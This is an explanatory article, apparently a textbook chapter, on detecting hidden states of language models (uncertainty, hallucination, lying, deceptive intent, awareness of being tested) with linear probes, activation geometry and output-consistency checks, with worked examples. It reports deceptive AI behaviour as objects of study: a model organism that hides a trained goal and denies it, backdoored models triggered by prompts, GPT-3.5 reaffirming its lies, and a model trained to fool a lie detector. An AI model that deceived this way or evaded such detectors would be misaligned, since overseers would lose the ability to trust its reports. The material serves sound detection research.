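# Detecting internal states of language models with activation geometry, linear probes and output consistency

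## What is an internal state of a language model, and what counts as detecting one?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and running the computation again. The computation has many layers between input and output, and an internal state is a property of it that the written text may not reveal, such as being unsure of an answer or believing a statement false while asserting it. Researchers build detectors for such states because the text can misrepresent them or leave them out. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) describes a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can test detectors on it. This model put the word "incidentally"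 into its answers to physics questions. It denied having any such goal unless the questioner supplied a password, so someone who read only the denials would have no evidence of the goal.

### From a text to a stack of vectors

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". Its four tokens become four vectors, which pass through a series of layers. The model uses the vector that the last layer produces for the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the layers must carry any information in the prompt that matters for the prediction into that vector. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a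 low one.

Each layer performs two operations. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" comes to reflect that "New" stood before it. A small feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, then transforms the vector of each token on its own. Both operations compute an update and add it to the vector that was already there. This running vector is the residual stream. With h(ℓ) for its value after layer ℓ, and leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule as follows:

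h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

The residual stream's value at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that because all layers read from and write to this shared stream, researchers can study a direction across layers even if they found it at only one.

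An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, so a text produces a grid of vectors with one row per layer and one column per token. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a text of 100 tokens yields about 13 million numbers. Anyone building a detector has to choose a small part of them, such as the activation of the last token at a middle layer. The model computes activations in the same way whether it or someone else wrote the text. Text the model wrote itself is called an on-policy response, and text that someone else supplies to record the model's activations is called teacher-forced text.

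Many detectors also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a direction in this space can represent a concept. Under this hypothesis, the strength of a concept in an activation h is roughly the projection φ·h, where φ is the concept's direction and φ·h is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with well-documented counterexamples. If a model encodes a property along a curve or spreads it over several interacting subspaces, a detector based on one direction may capture only part of it.

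### The states that detectors look for

To test a detector, researchers need ground truth, meaning an independent way to tell which cases had the state. How reliable this ground truth can be varies greatly between states.

**Uncertainty.** *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state, roughly how widely it scatters over alternatives. There is no ground truth for how unsure a model was, so most researchers test an uncertainty score against whether the answer was correct. This substitute is imperfect because a model can be unsure of a correct answer or confident in a wrong one. Correctness also depends on the matching rule. Exact matching rejects "$0.10" when the reference answer is "10 cents", while matching by meaning accepts it. Liang and colleagues note that papers compare results obtained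 under different rules as if the rules were the same.

Where a state is measured also matters. In an illustrative experiment with a small model, Liang and colleagues found that the sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on the same wrong answer, although the activation lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. For an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread across many phrasings of a single stance.

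**An upcoming factual error** is the easiest state to label. The resulting text is usually called a hallucination, a term that covers both content that conflicts with established facts and content that the supplied documents do not support. Researchers identify the first kind using reference answers, and the second by having human annotators compare the answer with the documents. But the label describes the text rather than the computation that produced it. A model that learned a false claim in training may repeat it with nothing unusual in its activations.

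To label a statement as one the model believes is false, researchers need an account of what a model believes. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural account from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text with similar content, when asked directly. Researchers then get the ground truth by asking the model plainly in a neutral setting and comparing its answer with what it says in the situation under study. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, caution that a prompt that seems to induce a lie may instead have changed what the model believes, in which case the model would be honest when it contradicts its earlier answer.

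**Deceptive intent.** Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes, hallucinations and even knowingly false statements made without such a purpose. They borrow a scale from research on animals, in which a stick insect deceives by its shape alone, an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a poker player bluffs to give the opponent a false belief. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice probably belongs at the opossum's level.

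To place a case on this scale, researchers have to vary the circumstances, above all what the target appears to believe, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Role-play makes the result harder to interpret, since a model instructed to play a dishonest character may not intend to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack the needed examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

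**Awareness of being tested** is a state in which the model's processing registers that its input comes from an evaluation rather than real use. A model in this state might feign helpfulness during tests and behave differently afterwards. Evaluators know which prompts are tests, but that label describes the prompt rather than the model's state. A detector trained on it may learn what test prompts look like, whether or not the model recognises them as tests. Closer substitutes for a label that describes the model's state would be the model's written reasoning, its answer to a direct question, or a change in its behaviour across a contrast pair (two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, here the signs of a test). All of these would miss a model that recognises the test but doesn't show it.

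### Readable, used, believed

If a classifier given only a model's activations correctly labels statements as true or false 90% of the time, something in those activations correlates with the labels. This does not show that the model uses that information, let alone that it believes the statements.

A probe can classify accurately without detecting the state it was meant to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart without error at one layer. Differences in the format of the tasks explained the whole result, so the information the probe used was about formatting.

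To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers intervene. One method, amnesic probing, deletes the probe's direction w from the activation:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The model then continues its computation with h′ in place of h. If its performance on the task drops sharply, the deleted information contributed to it. If performance doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because it may store a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution. Deletion can also leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts. Activation patching inserts information instead of deleting it. Researchers run the model on an input that has the property, copy the part of the activation that the probe reads, and insert it while the model processes an input without the property. If the output shifts towards the property, this is evidence that the model uses that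 part.

Belief asks for more. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that many internal states represent something without being beliefs, since a belief answers to a particular standard: it is defective if it is not true. A representation of what most people would say about a topic is not defective in that way when most people are wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein turn the idea into four conditions, each a matter of degree:

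- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it gives matching results for a statement and its paraphrase, and opposite results for a statement and its negation.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

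They illustrate the last condition with an imagined case in which a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using that representation. None of the conditions is enough alone. "True" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "believed by most Westerners" on any dataset of settled facts, so a probe that tracks one of these would look just as accurate, and testing for coherence would not rule it out either.

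How much of this evidence a detector needs depends on its purpose. A detector used as an alarm doesn't need proof of use or belief, as long as the readable signal persists in the cases that matter. Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Simple linear detectors distinguished inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Barez and colleagues accept such detectors for triage and auditing, but advise against using them to judge a model's safety or alignment. Smith and colleagues also question the example itself, because the misbehavior may be a conditioned reflex and so provide little evidence about a model that deceives on purpose.

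### What the three families of detectors need

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) sort detectors by what they can access. Black-box detectors use only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box detectors also use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and white-box detectors use its activations or other internals.

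Output-consistency checks ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that something may be wrong. Most need neither labels nor activations, and some work on a model that is available only as a web service. However, they require several complete answers to each question and a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, for example, uses such judgments to measure how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

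To train a supervised linear probe, researchers collect activations from cases labeled by whether the state was present or absent, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. Running the trained probe takes very little compute, because it only computes a weighted sum of activations the model already produces. Its weakness is that it depends on labels, and trustworthy labels may not exist for deceptive intent.

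Fitting an activation-geometry monitor requires activations but no labels for the state it is meant to detect. The monitor's score can be based on an activation's distance from typical ones, the spread among several activations, an activation's direction, or its path across the layers. Some monitors also need repeated sampling. INSIDE, for example, measures how much the activations of several sampled answers differ. Some detectors that are fitted without labels still need them for tuning. ReDeEP is a white-box detector that combines attention scores with a measure of how much the MLPs change the residual stream. Dubanowska and colleagues found that, with settings tuned on one dataset, it did no better than guessing on another.

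Liang and colleagues show that the kinds of access to a model form a chain, in which the activations determine the token probabilities, and these determine how the model's answers are distributed over meanings. Neither step can be reversed, because the first discards information such as the length of the activation vector and the second discards the wording. A white-box detector therefore has access to at least as much information as a black-box one, but it still has to extract what is relevant. FAR.AI's Deception Team, which favours white-box methods, concedes that a linear probe can extract only what the model represents linearly, and that text monitors bring broad knowledge to unfamiliar cases because they are language models themselves. Probes and text monitors may complement each other. *Activation Monitoring*, an abstract from 2024, reports that simple probes matched strong text classifiers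 and that the errors of the two were uncorrelated.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Every kind of detector produces a score for each case, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, a detector of wrong answers might score ten answers, five wrong (the positive cases, which it should flag) and five right (the negative cases). The wrong answers receive scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.25, and the right ones receive 0.80, 0.65, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

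| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of wrong answers flagged) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| False-positive rate (share of right answers flagged) | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of recall and the share of right answers left alone) | (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 | (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7 |

Both thresholds give the same balanced accuracy, but they suit different purposes because the lower one catches more errors and the higher one raises no false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The positive scores 0.95 and 0.85 are each higher than all five negative scores, 0.70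 is higher than four, 0.60 is higher than three and 0.25 is higher than two. The positive case therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are, which makes it useful for comparing datasets but means it doesn't show what share of a detector's flags will be false. If only 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the threshold of 0.50 flags 80 of them along with 3,960 right ones, so only about one flagged answer in fifty is actually wrong. Plain accuracy can hide missed cases, since a detector that never flags anything would be 99% accurate on the same answers, though its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. For rare states such as deception, recall at a very low false-positive rate is usually more informative.

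A high AUROC also doesn't show what a detector is detecting. Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a rule that ignores the answer and flags every case in which the task was to turn structured data into text. On the RAGTruth dataset, with answers from Llama-2 7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP. Annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of the answers to that task and in roughly half of the others, so a detector could score nearly as well as ReDeEP just by recognising the task. Within the data-to-text cases, ReDeEP scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

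## How do output-consistency checks work, and what do they miss?

Output-consistency checks assume that a model gives the correct answer nearly every time if it has learned a fact, but tends to give different answers across attempts if it hasn't, because many answers are then plausible. The temperature setting controls how often the model outputs unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it always outputs the most probable token, and researchers call the result the greedy answer.

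### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied this idea to whole passages. At the time ChatGPT gave its users only text, without token probabilities, so they designed a check that needs nothing else. It has three steps:

1. The model writes a main response at temperature 0.
2. Given the same prompt, it writes N more responses at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
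3. A comparison method scores each sentence of the main response against each of the N samples, and the average over the samples is the sentence's score. A high score means that the samples don't support the sentence.

They tried five comparison methods. In the most accurate one, a language model reads a sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. If 5 of the 20 samples support a sentence, 14 don't and one reply is unusable, the score is (14 + 0.5)/20 = 0.725. A cheaper method uses a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With z_e and z_c for this model's raw scores for "implies" and "contradicts", the sentence's score against one sample is

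P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

Of the other three methods, one measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample, one checks whether multiple-choice questions about the passage have the same answers in the samples, and one counts words. The simplest word count uses only the sentence's rarest word, on the theory that a name or date that rarely appears in 20 samples is probably invented.

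To test the methods, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people. Annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. Guessing would score 0.73, the share of sentences that were inaccurate. The language-model comparison scored 0.93 and the inference model almost the same, while GPT-3's own token probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.88. In a harder test, the methods had to find only the major errors, in passages that GPT-3 had not completely invented. Guessing scored 0.30 there and the best method 0.53, so even the best method was much less dependable at picking out serious errors in partly accurate passages.

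### Counting meanings instead of wordings

The main difficulty with short answers is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. A detector that compares strings would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as disagreement. To solve this problem, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring disagreement.

Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that someone who accepts either one must accept the other as well. The question counts as part of each answer, because "Paris" alone doesn't entail anything about France. An inference model checks a new answer against one member of each existing group, in both directions. If it finds mutual entailment, the answer joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. With p for the probability of each group, the semantic entropy is

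H = −Σ p log p

Kuhn and colleagues calculate p by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in a group. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a discrete version that needs no token probabilities. In this version, p is the share of sampled answers that fall into the group.

Suppose a model answers ten times what the capital of Australia is. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats,

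H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so seven answers of Sydney, two of Canberra and one of Melbourne would also give 0.80.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. The researchers aimed to detect confabulations, which are wrong claims that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random draw would have produced a different claim. They explicitly exclude errors that a model has learned from its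 training data and lies that it tells in pursuit of a reward.

The grouping step introduces its own errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the inference model's decisions by hand and agreed with 92.7% on one question set and 95.5% on another. Some errors occur when answers differ only in how much detail they give. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method marked a correct answer as a confabulation.

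A long passage makes many claims, and two samples may agree on some and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then had GPT-4 answer each question three times and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim.

### Avoiding the cost of repeated sampling

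Output-consistency checks take extra computing time. Semantic entropy with ten samples means generating ten answers besides the one the user sees. Grouping them takes up to 45 pairwise comparisons, though Kuhn and colleagues point out that the inference model is small and that generation takes most of the computation. SelfCheckGPT's language-model comparison takes more computation because it needs one call per sentence per sample. With 20 samples, a passage of eight sentences, about the average in the GPT-3 test, takes 160 calls. Using 4 samples instead of 20 reduces the computation and lowered the correlation between the scores and human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. EigenScore, the measure that INSIDE uses, requires the same extra sampling.

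Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put the extra cost of semantic entropy at 5 to 10 times that of a single answer. Their solution is to do the sampling only once, during training. For each training question they store the activation at one layer and one token as the model gives its greedy answer. They then sample ten answers at temperature 1, compute the discrete semantic entropy, and label the question "high" or "low". The cut-off between the labels is the value that leaves the entropies within each group closest to their group's mean. Finally they fit a linear probe that predicts the label from the activation h:

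P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Once trained, the probe needs a single forward pass, or one run of the model over the text. It can read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or a token at the end of the answer. Training doesn't require known correct answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Kossen and colleagues suspect that some of the highest values, on the biomedical question set BioASQ, came from recognising yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. A second experiment gives better evidence that the probe tracks entropy. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's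 predictions also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well entropy probes and accuracy probes detect wrong answers. Accuracy probes are linear probes trained on labels of correct and incorrect answers. Both kinds performed about equally well on the tasks used for training. On new tasks, the entropy probes had the higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and answer length, by between 0.022 and 0.105. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from the model's activations because it is a property of the model, whereas an accuracy probe may learn which subjects in the training data the model is bad at. The entropy probes still performed worse than full sampling.

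### Errors that repeat

If all ten answers to the question about Australia are Sydney, they form one group with p = 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten answers of Canberra. An entropy probe does not help, because even a perfect one would predict 0.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such cases are. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. If even one sample differs, the error is inconsistent. They counted both kinds in nine models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, and the counts for the smallest and largest models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, show the pattern:

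| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors do not decline in the same way. In both model series, self-consistent errors peaked at a middle size (7 or 8 billion parameters) and then fell somewhat. Resampling can still catch only a smaller share of the large models' errors. Tan and colleagues attribute some self-consistent errors to misconceptions that are common online, such as the belief that aluminium is the lightest structural metal (it is magnesium), but they did not have the training data to confirm this.

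They then tested four types of detector on each kind of error. One uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Another, called P(True), asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability of "True". The other two are semantic entropy and a probe, in this case a small neural network trained on the answer's last activation. Averaged over four models and two question sets, the AUROCs were as follows:

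| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with cross-model probe | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with cross-model probe | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having no disagreement between samples. It falls below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary between samples and so have higher entropy than the errors. The probe's decline is more informative because the probe doesn't compare answers. It lost 0.10 to 0.14, which suggests that the model's activations also distinguish these errors less clearly from correct answers.

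The cross-model probe in the table brings in a second model, the verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer as teacher-forced text, and a separate probe learns to recognise errors from the verifier's activations. The combined score is

score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V

where s_M and s_V are the scores from the original model's probe and the verifier's probe, and λ is a weight chosen on held-out data. This recovers a little more than half of the probe's loss on self-consistent errors. It works because models often repeat different mistakes. Of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on SciQ, a set of science questions, the five other models that Tan and colleagues checked repeated between 13% and 29%, and on TriviaQA between 5% and 14%. Larger verifiers helped more, probably in part because they know more of the answers. The method also needs labelled examples and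 a second model whose activations are accessible.

More recent studies suggest that the methods used to train current chat models make agreement less informative. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that models give less varied answers after developers tune them on human preferences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, all ten sampled answers fell into a single group for 40% of the questions. Sampling-based detectors give every answer to those questions the same score, so they perform exactly at chance (0.5). For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% before this tuning to 28.5% after it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the grouping method. When answers were grouped by embedding similarity, the TruthfulQA figure was 79% instead of 40%.

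Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of the same models on and off and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The log-probability of an answer also became an unreliable signal, since it could predict correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on.

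The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes checks that resample answers to one question from checks that compare answers to paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes persistent errors that a model repeats whatever the prompt. In its example, Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version make the same medical mistake, but only the tuned version makes it consistently. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were also more prone to known medical mistakes, after accounting for their medical benchmark scores. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes were.

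The performance of semantic entropy can therefore vary widely with the questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), its AUROC on TruthfulQA was only 0.58, well below that of probes. The test used five samples at temperature 0.7, which leaves less room for disagreement than the usual ten at temperature 1, but TruthfulQA also targets misconceptions, which a model is likely to repeat across samples. One way to address this is to pair entropy with a detector that can respond to other errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) trains a probe on correctness labels and uses a two-input logistic regression to combine its score with semantic entropy, or with an entropy probe's estimate of it.

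### Comparing answers is different from judging them

Many consistency checks use a second model to decide whether two texts agree. This task is narrower than that of a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is right, though the two are easy to confuse. An inference model can sort ten answers into Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne without any information about Australia. When Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group answers, they asked it only whether one answer entailed another.

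The two approaches therefore fail on different cases. A judge that can correctly name the capital of Australia will reject Sydney however often the first model repeats it. If the judge lacks that fact, it has little basis for assessing the answer, but a consistency check can still flag an answer that changes from one sample to the next. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that judges without a reference answer agree with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. It also cites an audit by Ding in which confident errors recurred across models from different providers, so agreement between several judges is only conditional evidence that an answer is right.

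Some methods combine comparing answers and judging them. P(True) has a model judge its own answer, and Farquhar and colleagues used a version that first shows the model its other sampled answers. SAC3, described in the 2025 survey, rephrases the question and also compares the model's answers with another model's. Comparing across models can expose an error that one model repeats, but only if the other model doesn't share it.

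### Why a steady liar passes, and what follow-up questions add

Resampling detects uncertainty, so it can miss a lie that a model tells consistently. For example, a developer's prompt might have a model play a pet-shop salesperson who must sell a breed known for poor health. If the model tells every customer that the breed is robust, ten samples will agree and the semantic entropy will be 0. Asking the model to confirm its story doesn't help much either. In tests reported in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions and never admitted to lying when simply asked whether it had just lied.

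Pacchiardi and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model gives the right answer under an ordinary prompt. Instead of drawing the suspicious answer again, they keep it in the conversation and ask 48 fixed yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with its subject:

- 24 are about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie.
- 10 are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia.
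- 14 have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues ask each question separately, resetting the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie. A logistic regression takes the 48 answers, coded as zeros and ones, and estimates the probability that the model lied. They trained it on answers that GPT-3.5 gave after being told to lie or to be honest. The method therefore needs labelled examples, unlike semantic entropy, but not activations or knowledge of the fact in dispute. Because the regression combines the answers, no single one has to reveal the lie. In an online discussion of the work, they report that on one dataset the lying model called its previous statement accurate 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the honest model.

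The detector was nearly perfect on new topics and new instructions to lie, with AUROCs of about 0.99. For role-play scenarios like the pet shop, where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction, it scored 0.76. When a model agreed with a wrong answer that the user had suggested, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing. Replacing each yes or no with the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" raised that to 0.74, but this requires access to those probabilities. On nine fine-tuned LLaMA models not used to train it, the detector scored from 0.46 to 1.00. A high AUROC also didn't guarantee accurate lie detection, because some settings needed a different threshold, and finding it takes labelled data from that setting.

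The detector picks up a model's tendency to lie more than the falsity of a particular statement. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. When they put a true answer after an instruction to lie, it still reported a lie. In another test, they told a lying model to "forget the previous instruction" and answer correctly, or to "ignore the previous instruction" and answer truthfully. The detector put the chance of further lies at 76% after the first wording and 17% after the second, but the actual rates were 28% and 1%. (The paper printed the two actual rates the wrong way round, and Pacchiardi and colleagues corrected them in the discussion.) The detector ranked the two wordings correctly, but its probabilities were far too high. The discussion also mentions unpublished experiments in which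 a model trained against the detector easily learned to fool it, since the model only had to learn the right replies to a fixed list of questions.

Researchers have since used follow-up questions for other purposes. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) asks a model questions such as "Are you sure?" to predict its performance from its outputs alone. Other researchers combine a question with a probe, so the method doesn't depend on the model replying honestly. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model the question in its title and applies a probe to the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no. The probe's median balanced accuracy across the tested models was 0.82, or 0.79 when the question asked about honesty or truthfulness instead.

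*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) goes further by appending a prewritten exchange before the probe reads the activations. In it, the user asks whether the response was truthful and the assistant says yes. With Llama models, this improved detection on two datasets, one of them by a large margin, and made no difference on a third. With Qwen models, it lowered the detector's AUROC across the datasets.

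## How does a supervised linear probe work, and what does it read?

The supervised linear probe began as a way to study networks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit it to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2016 used linear classifiers to find out what information could be read linearly from each layer of a trained network. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published SAPLMA, which classifies statements as true or false from a model's activations, using a small feed-forward network rather than a linear probe. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, call SAPLMA a logistic regression when they review earlier work, but run it as a feed-forward network in their own tests.

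### From labelled texts to a decision

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one by whether the state or property is present.
2. Run the model over the texts and store its activations at one layer.
3. Decide which tokens to read and, if there are several, how to combine them into one score. Researchers call this pooling.
4. Fit a weight vector w and an offset b that separate the two groups.
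5. Set a threshold, using labelled examples that played no part in the fit.

The first step needs care because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups, including incidental differences in wording. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o write the training examples, but the first batch relied too heavily on particular words. So they had GPT-4o invent situations, then write queries for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. After discarding ambiguous cases, they ran a classifier based only on which words occur, and removed examples whose label could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

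McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and testing on the rest. Lee and colleagues measured how much the choice of layer matters for detecting hallucinated answers. The best layer was 12–14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 14–16 for Mistral-7B, and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. Probes at the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. Averaging the probes from the five layers that did best in cross-validation gave 0.954. The gain over the middle layer is small in AUROC, but Lee and colleagues calculate that it removes 15–20% of the false positives when the threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

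### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression computes a score s = w·h + b from an activation h, then converts the score to a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The entropy probes also use logistic regression.

With y = 1 for texts that have the property and y = 0 for the others, the fitting procedure looks for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum over the N training texts is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

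The difference-of-means method needs no such search. With μ₁ for the average activation of the texts that have the property and μ₀ for the average of the rest, the direction and the score are

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

s = δ·h − δ·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2

The subtracted term puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates and there were six training texts. The averages are μ₀ = (2, 3) and μ₁ = (4, 3), so δ = (2, 0), and the difference-of-means score is twice the first coordinate minus 6. The last column uses w = (2, −2) and b = 0, which are like the weights logistic regression finds here when the penalty is weak.

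| Property | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Score with w = (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (0, 1) | −6 | −2 |
| Absent | (2, 3) | −2 | −2 |
| Absent | (4, 5) | 2 | −2 |
| Present | (2, 1) | −2 | 2 |
| Present | (4, 3) | 2 | 2 |
| Present | (6, 5) | 6 | 2 |

With a threshold of zero, the difference-of-means probe misclassifies two of the six texts. Its AUROC is 0.78, counting ties as half. The other weights separate the groups perfectly and give each text's correct label a probability of 0.88. In both groups, the two coordinates rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the property, and subtracting the second from the first cancels this shared variation. The difference of means gives the second coordinate zero weight because its average is the same in both groups.

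The penalty limits the size of the weights. In the example, increasing w from (2, −2) to (5, −5) lowers the first part of L from 0.13 to 0.007, so without a penalty the weights could grow forever. With thousands of coordinates, they would also fit noise. A very strong penalty turns w back towards δ. In tests by Lee and colleagues, adding a fairly strong penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952.

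### Pooling over tokens

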